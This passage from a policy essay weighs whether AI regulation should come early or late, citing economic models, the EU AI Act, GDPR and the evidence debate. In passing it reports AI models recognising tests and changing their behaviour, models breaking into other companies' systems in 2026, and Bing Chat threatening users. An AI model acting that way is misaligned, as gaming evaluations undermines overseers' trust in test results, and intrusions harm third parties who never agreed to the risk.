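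Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will happen, with an expected wait of 20 years if it does. Half the sectors that adopt the technology can't switch back, and the damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is still coming from 20% to about 8%. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

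Faster progress calls for slower adoption if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of their total value. If the damage would be less than what the technology produces, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

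In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They show that a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting the others use it. They ask readers to treat these conclusions with caution because economists know little about the true values of the model's parameters, and because early use might itself teach people how to use AI safely.

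*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) starts from that last possibility. In its two-period model, harm comes to light only if people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 30% chance of a harm of 4. The first period then has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would not adopt AI. But full use reveals whether the harm is real. The planner then stops if AI is harmful and otherwise continues, gaining 1 in the second period. With the second period weighted at 0.9, this adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, so adopting AI is worth 0.43 overall.

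The calculation works only because the planner can stop. If adoption were permanent, the planner would learn of the harm but could not act on it, and full adoption would be worth −0.38. Gans finds that when adoption is permanent, the chance to learn by use should make optimists more cautious, while pessimists may have reason to try AI on a small scale. When society can learn in the laboratory, it does not need to adopt AI to do so. Gans also recommends investing in ways to limit harm, such as cybersecurity, before anyone knows whether the harm is real. In the worked example, such investment would raise *e*.

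Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model how a regulator can learn from an AI system's use while limiting how many people are exposed to it. They quote Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who thinks the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". In their model, a regulator who is unsure about a system first requires the developer to release it to a limited number of people, then uses the results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw it.

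Guerreiro and colleagues compare limiting the number of users with taxes, which economists often prefer for dealing with harm to outsiders. Their model assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are. If the government taxes damage after it happens, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the system anyway. A tax on expected damage would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would therefore pretend to be pessimistic. Limiting the number of users avoids both problems. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that their two-stage policy gives the best possible outcome for society, but they judge that outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so the policy may not be best if the regulator is too fearful.

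The policy also depends on being able to withdraw the system. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a trial has no value if release is permanent, and the regulator must permit or forbid the system at once based on what it already believes. A trial release of an open-weight system would be permanent. A trial is practical for a system that stays on its developer's servers, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic began in April 2026 and meant to reveal risks before wider use. Anthropic did this voluntarily, which fits their model, where developers sometimes run trials without a rule requiring them. The model also predicts that such voluntary trials will often include more people than is best for society.

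The models differ mainly on where information comes from, and for AI that depends on the harm. Many of the effects on jobs, schools and users' mental health appear only when large numbers of people use a product, so Gans's assumption fits them better. Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities much earlier and without wide adoption, as they did with the cryptographic weaknesses and the break-ins of 2026.

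### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by doing and learning by waiting together. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. The firm learns from each increase in scale and from the passage of time. Scaling up is irreversible, so learning by doing risks permanent harm, while learning by waiting delays any benefits.

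The firm is also keener to scale up than society would like, because it either bears less of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. It may know more than the regulator as well. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy would best protect society when the regulator doesn't know what the firm is learning or how much keener it is to scale up.

The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the firm can scale up the technology in each period and is adjusted as new information arrives. For example, a regulator might let a developer double its computing power this year, stop it partway if tests reveal a danger, and set next year's cap based on the results. Below the cap, the firm chooses its own pace and pays no penalty. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has.

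Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the firm learns and however eager it is. If the firm wants to go faster than the regulator would, the cap stops it. If the firm goes slower, it must have a reason to hold back. Since the firm is keener than society to scale up, any reason good enough for the firm is good enough for society. The regulator therefore benefits from the firm's private knowledge without having to learn it.

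They also prove that, if the number of possible technology levels is finite, an adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because a government can't easily bind its successors. A promise to keep a tax or a fixed cap might lose its justification as people learn more about AI, and firms that expected this could act accordingly.

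The same policy works if slowing down also gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by assuming that a bad technology can become good over time, but is less likely to the further the firm has scaled it up. Waiting is then valuable even if nobody learns anything, which is similar to the argument that safety work needs a head start.

The proofs support a type of policy, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how tight the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. The proofs also assume that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit, which would be difficult if a developer were using a model only inside its own company.

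They are also unsure whether the time for limits has come, and say that AI may still be some distance from warranting any policy action. They judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm" and scaling has taught people a great deal about benefits and dangers. The last point strongly supports the wait-and-see stance, since a pause in 2023 would have delayed much of what people now know about these models.

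Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the first of that summer's break-ins. Those incidents give their point some further support, because developers learned something important from more capable models without a catastrophe. But a few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety when one might take decades to appear. With the numbers in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three such years lower the probability of a disaster only from 20% to about 18%.

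## The cost of rules written too early

In the worked example, waiting was usually the better choice if the early rule prevented only half the harm, so it matters a good deal whether early rules fail (W4). People who think they do have several kinds of failure in mind, each of which affects some rules much more than others.

### Aiming at the wrong thing

When steam trains were new, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall in The Regulatory Review, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour. They paid too little attention to the pressure vessels, which sometimes exploded.

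Leicht describes a similar problem with the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters began with deployed systems, such as software that screens job applicants. When general-purpose models became dominant, lawmakers added late provisions for them, including thresholds for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and duties to fulfil before release. Developers then found that a model could do more if it computed for longer during each use, which is called inference scaling, and they began releasing models in frequent small steps. Thresholds for training compute don't account for ability gained during use, and duties tied to release are hard to apply to a model that keeps changing. According to Leicht, the EU had to adjust again through a code of practice, and California's SB 1047 would have had the same problem.

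Leicht doubts that the drafters could have done better. The same chips can serve many purposes, so nobody could have foreseen inference scaling by watching who bought them. Dickinson and Frazier add that a fixed threshold also catches more models every year, until a rule meant for a few of the largest models applies to ordinary ones. In July 2025 the European Commission set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ operations, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that at least 201 models had already crossed it.

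A common reply is that legislators can leave definitions to an agency, as the AI Act partly does. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which include models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. As Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to qualify, and the Commission can designate other models on other grounds. A developer can contest the presumption by showing what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

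The Commission can also revise its guidelines without a new law. Between the draft and final versions, it raised the general-purpose threshold from 10²² to 10²³ and added a test based on the kind of output a model produces, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes.

This addresses much of the complaint about thresholds, but an agency can't correct a law that regulates the wrong thing. Ball, for instance, wants rules to apply to companies rather than models, a change the Commission could not make in a guideline. Broad wording has limits too. Dickinson and Frazier point to the US Copyright Act of 1976, which covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts have struggled to apply it to works made with AI.

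Rules that impose heavy duties based on a technical measurement are the most likely to fail this way. But a duty to report serious incidents works much the same however a model gained its abilities. Partly for this reason, Leicht supports reporting duties, whistleblower protections and outside testing, though he thinks nobody knows enough yet for comprehensive regulation.

### Lock-in

Ball's main fear is that governments can't easily drop a badly aimed rule. "Regulation invites path dependency", he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025, meaning that early choices limit later ones.

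Ball's example is open-weight models. If many people can build and run strong AI, no single company gains too much power over everyone else. Rules written to control dangerous models could suppress open-weight ones and so remove a check on the largest companies. Ball accepts that open-weight models may turn out to be harmful, but he argues that a government that doesn't yet know should avoid fixing an answer in law. He accepts small steps in the meantime.

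Dickinson and Frazier warn that bad rules also spread. A California flammability rule for furniture fabric effectively became a national standard. Manufacturers across the country used flame-retardant chemicals to meet it, and people understood the harm to health only later.

The AI Act is a recent test of how hard an early rule is to change. The EU first amended it in mid-2026, about two years after adopting it, according to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the changes to late technical standards, unclear governance and higher-than-expected compliance costs.

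Apart from postponing some duties, lawmakers changed a good deal of the content. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main amendments:

- AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a "safety component", which would have brought stricter duties, unless its failure would endanger people.
- Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue or assets can use simplified procedures.
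- The EU's AI Office gained sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.
- The EU banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or of children.

The last change added a rule rather than removing one, because the original Act had not banned such systems. The Act had been too weak in one place as well as too burdensome in others.

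Europe's lawmakers were therefore able to correct an early law fairly quickly. Their case was easier than most because they changed many of the duties before those duties applied, when companies had invested less in complying. The US government also pressed heavily for changes, according to Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left in the Parliament complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several other groups wanted to simplify the Act further. The Act kept its basic design. It still sorts AI by risk, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* notes, and the original proposal left the duties on general-purpose models materially unchanged, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*.

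The absence of rules can become entrenched as well. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting for the facts about AI to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Italy's experience shows how quickly people can start to rely on a product. On 1 April 2023 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which was then about four months old. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, quote a complaint that it was already "an essential part" of developers' daily routine. They also find tentative evidence that Italians turned to tools that hide a user's location. The authority lifted the ban within the month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so a government that tried to restrict it would meet far more resistance.

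Rules that create a licensing system, a new agency or a market structure are the hardest to undo, because people build careers and businesses around them. Governments that wait face the same difficulty with unregulated consumer products, because the public comes to depend on them. Models used only inside the companies that develop them pose less of this problem, since the public hasn't come to depend on a model it can't use.

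### Lost learning

Dickinson and Frazier argue more broadly that lawmakers are "far more likely to err by acting rashly than by delaying". In their view, good rules come from experience, and a restriction cuts that experience short. If a state bans AI companions for teenagers, for example, it will see fewer of the harms but also learn less about which designs cause them.

Those who favor waiting cite early rules that went wrong. These cases show that regulating too early can do harm, but not that it is a more common mistake than regulating too late. Showing that would require a similar count of late rules, including those that came after people had been hurt. In the forty-year review of environmental and safety regulation in the UCLA Law Review, regulators succeeded with some new technologies and struggled with others, which doesn't support a general presumption for or against acting early.

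The argument applies best to bans and design requirements, which stop people from trying things. Disclosure and testing rules can inform a government, and Leicht values them partly because they would show policymakers how the technology is changing. Dickinson and Frazier reply that paperwork is useless if nobody in government can evaluate it. They cite the environmental impact statements that US federal law requires, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million on average. A government audit office found little information on the costs and benefits of the whole process. Officials would likewise learn little from an AI disclosure rule unless the government also hired people who understood the reports.

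If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, and compulsory reviews of whether the law worked. Both measures would also limit lock-in. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will adopt them, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

### What the EU's privacy law did to apps

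Economists have measured some of what people lose when rules discourage new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The regulation gave people rights over their personal data and exposed companies to large fines. The paper tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019.

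About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. Over a year or so, about a third of all available apps disappeared. Most of them had few users, and together they accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so consumers probably lost little when they left.

The fall in new apps was more serious. The number entering the store fell by 47.2% after the law took effect. The missing apps included some that people would have wanted. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%. If developers could have told in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the weak ones.

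Janßen and colleagues then estimated the long-run loss of consumer surplus, the benefit people get from apps beyond what they pay. Their estimate depends heavily on their assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| The number of apps falls by 47.2%, and nobody can predict which will succeed | 32% |
| The same fall, but developers can predict success slightly | 17.5% |
| The same fall at random, but apps are much closer substitutes | About 13% |
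| The number of apps falls by only a third, at random | About 20% |

The study has no control group, because the GDPR affected apps almost everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left Google's store, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from each of six countries outside the EU. Something other than the GDPR could have caused a worldwide fall. Google, for example, was removing apps that broke its own rules during these years, though its main privacy campaigns came well before or well after the law. The GDPR is still the likelier cause, because apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't, and the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store.

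The estimates also leave out the privacy people gained. Janßen and colleagues put the loss at $28.74 per user per year and use values from other studies to put the privacy gain at $1.13 to $11.25. With the 13% loss in the table, the cost would be about $12, close to the top of that range. They place little weight on the dollar figures and decline to say whether the GDPR was a mistake.

For AI policy, the study is better evidence about broad rules than about early ones, because the app market was already large and several years old when the GDPR took effect. Still, the loss was so large because nobody could tell which products would succeed, and that reason should apply at least as strongly to a young technology. The lesson is mainly about rules that bind every developer, however small, since a duty that applied to only five frontier developers could not have driven out a million apps.

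### A month without ChatGPT

Italy's ban is closer to the subject because it abruptly restricted a new AI product. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used the code-sharing site GitHub. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an earlier version of the study from April 2023 based on about 8,000 professional users, reported that Italian output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered.

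The larger study replaced that finding. Experienced programmers' overall output did not fall, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting its mistakes.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore looked instead at the stock market value of Italian firms. WashU's *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy* reports that they found the ban hurt firms' productivity and affected how investors behaved. Investors price in what they expect over many years, so the two results can both be right. Neither is strong evidence about a lasting ban, because Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four working days on either side of the ban, other AI tools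 remained available, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than current models.

Some people argue that regulation can help innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites British financial start-ups that tested products in a sandbox, under a regulator's supervision. Their funding rose by 15%, and they were 50% more likely to raise capital. But a sandbox lets selected firms experiment, so this is evidence for one careful design, not for regulation in general. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI provider and the firms that build on its work. In the model, a minimum safety standard need not reduce what they invest, but one set too high could force the provider out of the market.

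### Who benefits from the rules

A rule that costs every firm the same amount burdens small firms more. US rules, for example, require operators to keep a drone in sight unless they obtain a waiver, and Chisholm argues that Amazon and Alphabet can afford the application process more easily than a start-up can.

Large companies may therefore want regulation. The investor Elad Gil warned of this in *AI Regulation*, about nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Gil also worried about regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, for instance because they hope to work in it later. Cochrane similarly argued on the Cato Institute's podcast in July 2026 that an AI company may spend $100 billion on a model that is out of date within months, so it strongly wants to keep competitors from building on its ideas.

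Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them. Under the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most companies that adapt a model will use far less.

Exemptions do less to prevent capture, which grows with officials' discretion. Companies have much more to gain from capturing an agency that decides which models may be released than one that only publishes what developers report. The companies' motives also don't determine whether a rule is good. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, finds that staff who work on safety and fairness often use existing or expected laws to persuade their managers to fund that work. This works especially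 well in organisations with established legal and compliance departments. A rule that favours large companies can therefore also make them more careful.

### Whether existing law is enough

New rules would be wasteful if existing laws already covered the same harms. Chisholm lists US laws on fraud, negligence, product safety, discrimination in hiring and lending, price-fixing and identity theft, none of which exempts AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Dickinson and Frazier make the same case for defamation law, which has never depended on whether a human wrote the false statement.

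The EU later accepted part of this argument. Its 2026 amendments to the AI Act let the Commission limit the Act's duties where laws on products such as toys, lifts or medical devices already impose similar ones. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the amendments also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery, so any AI requirements will come through machinery law. Duplication is a strong objection to AI-specific rules on ordinary consumer and workplace harms, where a court or regulator can already act.

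The cost of writing rules too early is a weaker objection to rules about dangerous capabilities. Existing law can deter careless behaviour, since companies want to avoid being sued, but a court usually acts only after someone has been hurt. If a developer privately discovers that its model can help people make a biological weapon, nobody has been hurt yet, so nobody can sue. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slow courts are better than a hasty statute that locks in a mistake. That is reasonable for small, frequent harms, because judges can learn from each case. But after a catastrophe, the company responsible might be unable to compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. Ball, despite his doubts about regulation, grants that there is a case that markets, insurance and liability handle very unlikely disasters badly.

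Liability can also discourage innovation. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) cites a study of medical implants by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo. When the companies that supplied polymers for implants suddenly faced a much higher risk of being sued, the development of new implants suffered badly. The article presents this as a warning about new AI laws, but the warning applies equally to the lawsuits that would replace them.

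Chisholm allows exceptions. Lawmakers who want a rule before anyone is hurt should name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to that danger. A duty to report dangerous test results could meet those conditions, but a general AI statute probably couldn't.

### Cochrane's objection to anticipated problems

Cochrane set a similar test in economic terms. Responding to the economists' letter of July 2026, he said that anyone who proposes a regulation should first document a market failure, show that the regulation would fix it, and consider how regulators might fail. He thought the letter had done none of this. Its signatories said that nobody understood what AI would do, yet wanted to steer it. Cochrane said that nobody told Orville Wright how to set the flaps on his aeroplane, and that people made flying safe by fixing problems as they came up.

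He was talking mainly about unemployment, and he is fairly convincing on that subject. Governments measure employment every month, most job losses come gradually, and policies such as unemployment benefits can expand after the losses begin. He saw little sign of AI in employment or productivity figures, and concluded that governments could react "in real time".

Cochrane himself ranks cybersecurity and unknown dangers above job losses, and the market failure is easier to identify there. When a company's model breaks into someone else's computers, as happened several times in 2026, the victim bears much of the damage without having agreed to the risk. This is the same market failure as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and it existed before the first incident. The comparison with aviation is also less reassuring for such risks, since investigators could learn from each crash because the damage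 was limited to one aircraft.

Cochrane's objection to requiring government approval before release is harder to answer. A chatbot is a means of communication, and he expects that officials with the power to block one would soon ask it who won the 2020 election, or about Tiananmen Square. Chinese officials already censor models in this way. Parliament or Congress could limit officials to a published list of tests, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons, but a later government could add to the list.

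## How much evidence should come before regulation

Chisholm and Cochrane's tests for new rules leave open how strong the evidence of a danger has to be. The question is hard to settle for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this evidence dilemma but make no specific policy recommendations.

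More testing would help, but a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the same survey, models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

### What counts as enough evidence

People who want evidence before regulation differ on what evidence they require. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of their demands and criticises them. The strictest standard requires harm that has already happened. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped create weapons. This standard works for common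 harms, since a government can respond to the first cases and protect everyone else, but it would delay regulation of catastrophic risks until a catastrophe had happened.

In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) mean little, because there are no past cases to check them against. They argue that policymakers should therefore not act on such estimates.

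In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), the venture capitalist Martin Casado argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing computer systems already make possible. A researcher could measure this by giving one group a model and another only a search engine, then comparing how far each gets with a dangerous task. If both groups do equally well, the model adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

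An estimate of marginal risk depends on what the researcher counts as an existing tool. If last year's models count, each new model may seem to add little risk, even when the total increase over several years is large. Casper and colleagues add that any forecast of marginal risk is partly speculative, so a government that waited to understand that risk fully might never act.

Casado complained in 2024 that the discussion of marginal risk was still mostly hypothetical. That is no longer true of hacking, since ordinary software does not leave a test and break into other companies' systems by itself. There is also some evidence about biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record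 at the time, but the trials address Casado's complaint.

Others think the amount of evidence required should depend on the policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks that motivate it should meet "a high evidentiary standard". In the meantime, it recommends more research on risks and defences, more transparency about how developers build AI, and better tools for monitoring harm after release.

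The worked example of a rule that costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100 helps show why a varying standard makes sense. If *C* is the cost of the rule, *H* the harm and *e* the share of the harm that late action still prevents, acting now is cheaper than waiting when the probability of the danger is above

*C* / (*C* + *H*(1 − *e*)).

When late action prevents half the harm, the probability has to be above about 17%. If the rule cost 50, the probability would have to be above 50%, which supports demanding stronger evidence before a more expensive commitment. But if the harm were also 1,000 instead of 100, the probability would only have to be above about 9%. A standard of evidence that depends on how much a policy commits us to, and ignores how bad the harm could be, will therefore be too strict for catastrophes.

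During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that models could ever pose catastrophic risks. It took them to be implying that governments should leave those risks alone until they knew more.

Bommasani and several co-authors developed their position in *Science* in 2025. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* still gives evidence priority and recommends focusing on marginal risk. However, it also discusses how policy can speed up the production of evidence, and acknowledges that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes a further proposal, that policymakers should help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. The group was now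 much closer to its critics, since both wanted governments to help create the evidence.

### Why the evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence leaves out some of AI's risks, and will continue to do so unless governments intervene. If they are right, waiting for more evidence would delay regulation without filling those gaps.

Developers can disclose evidence selectively. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Nobody was in danger, and Microsoft fixed the problem, but it never published an account of the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour, which other researchers could have learned from. A developer can also publish the facts with a favourable interpretation. Mowshowitz reports criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood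 as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

Another bias is toward harms that are easier to study. Researchers can readily detect when a model insults a demographic group and train it to stop, but it is harder to find out whether the model still associates that group with worse jobs or traits. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many safety benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general ability, so a high score could simply mean that the model was more capable.

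Some failures have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect warnings. A short record of success is weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 39% of the time. But the engineers had warnings, so Challenger is a better example of people ignoring evidence than of evidence being impossible to get.

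Researchers may share a point of view. Casper and colleagues cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which technical performance was by far the most common value and user rights and ethical principles were rare. In another study they cite, most of the computer science professors sampled had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. Both findings suggest that researchers may have looked harder for benefits than for harms, though neither shows that a particular result is wrong.

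### Tobacco, fossil fuels and conflicts of interest

Casper and colleagues' most pointed comparison is with earlier debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies funded doubt about the science and then argued that the evidence was too uncertain to justify action. To show how similar the language can be, they print three unattributed quotations, one each about tobacco, climate change and AI, and ask the reader to guess which is which.

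A demand for more evidence before regulating AI can be right even if dishonest people once made the same demand, and past cases in which it was wrong don't show how often it is right. The tobacco industry, moreover, was disputing evidence that existed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe. The comparison with AI is strongest where companies know more than the public. Fossil fuel companies had internal reports that anticipated severe harm, and AI developers likewise hold much of the best evidence about their own models.

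Incentives are also more mixed in AI than they were in tobacco. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which accepts much of the comparison, points out that some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers of their own technology, which tobacco executives did not do. These leaders may have selfish reasons, such as persuading regulators that only their companies can solve the problem. If so, companies can exaggerate a risk as well as hide one, and a government has reason to check alarming claims from industry as carefully as reassuring ones.

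Casper and colleagues also accuse Bommasani and colleagues of concealing conflicts of interest in their 2024 article. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the article's seventeen authors had business affiliations that it did not list. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded companies that future AI regulation might affect. In October 2024, Bommasani and colleagues added a disclaimer: "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation." They also stated that the article gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider the disclaimer inadequate because it does not identify the affiliations.

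That criticism is fair, since policymakers can't allow for an interest they don't know about. It affects how much to trust the authors' judgement, but not whether costly policies need strong evidence. The arithmetic above supports that requirement, whoever proposes it. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single group, and thank Bommasani for discussing the subject with them.

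### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about AI may justify delaying substantive regulation but makes process regulation more urgent. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone the ban, because officials might prohibit something harmless. It is also a reason to require the label, because the label supplies missing information.

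Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures to help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Developers would have to register frontier models with the government, including those they use only internally, and report their risk assessments, computing power, shutdown procedures and serious incidents. Outside experts would do their own assessments, and the law would protect whistleblowers. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared these measures with existing policy in Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and found large gaps in all seven.

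Without such duties, developers may have reason not to write things down. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help the other side in a lawsuit, and Casper and colleagues cite a 1981 case against Ford as an example of internal documents contributing to a defeat. This weakens the case for relying on existing law, because although lawsuits bring facts to light, as Dickinson and Frazier argue, the prospect of one can also discourage a company from recording them.

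In one worked example, a monitoring programme costs 1 and raises the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90%. A real danger costs 20 in all with a timely warning and 100 without one, so monitoring lowers the average cost of a real danger from 60 to 28. That saving of 32 justifies the programme if the danger is more than about 3% likely. A preventive rule costs 10 whether or not the danger is real. Without monitoring, adopting the rule now costs less on average than waiting if the danger is more than about 17% likely. With monitoring, waiting costs 1 plus 28 times the probability of the danger, so the threshold for adopting the rule rises to about 32%. In this example, weak evidence is enough to justify monitoring, but the rule requires stronger evidence once monitoring is in place.

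This holds only if monitoring works. If the same programme raised the chance of a timely warning to just 55%, it would never be the best choice. The government would do better to wait below about 17% and to adopt the rule above that. Environmental impact statements, Dickinson and Frazier's example, are also process regulation, and they are expensive without clearly informing anyone.

Casper and colleagues are therefore too quick to call the costs of a registration duty "practically negligible", but they are right that mistakes matter less with registration than with a ban. If a threshold based on training compute catches the wrong model, a registration duty makes the developer fill in some unnecessary forms, whereas a ban on release could deprive the public of a useful product.

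Critics of process regulation also fear that it will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. Their reply depends on policymakers reading the information correctly. One alarming incident report could produce a hasty law, though without a reporting duty the same incident might still produce one, with fewer facts available to lawmakers.

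### What would justify a pause

People who reject current evidence as too weak rarely say what would be strong enough. Narayanan did so in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher. Cotra asked him to imagine a randomised trial in which AI successfully guided ordinary high-school students through making smallpox, including ordering DNA fragments and evading the suppliers' identity checks. She asked whether he would then support a pause in AI development until the defences were better.

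Narayanan hoped earlier tests would reveal the danger before it reached that point, and his first response would be to tighten checks on materials and customers. He could still imagine supporting some form of pause if the trial was convincing and the pause would limit attackers' access. A pause would not limit their access if open-weight models were already as good as frontier models.

The trial would measure marginal risk without hurting anyone, so a government could hold to a strict standard of evidence without waiting for victims. The condition about access is harder to meet. If Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of the gap between public and frontier models is right, a government would have at most a few months to run the trial, accept the result and stop the relevant models from becoming public. Cotra similarly worried that a government might get the result in 2027 and wish it had restricted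 open-weight models in 2025.

Narayanan saw some value in keeping that option but doubted that it justified restrictions in advance. He thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they limited people's freedom because of speculative risks. He also wanted anyone proposing an intervention to name something observable that would change gradually as the danger grew.

Cotra suggested looking at how much AI speeds up staff inside the companies and how much authority the companies give it. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI systems were leading teams and moving large sums of money. He strongly supported transparency measures that could reveal this, and thought that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. Narayanan, a leading sceptic of early restrictions, thus agrees with Casper and colleagues on process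 regulation.

### Disclosure and its costs

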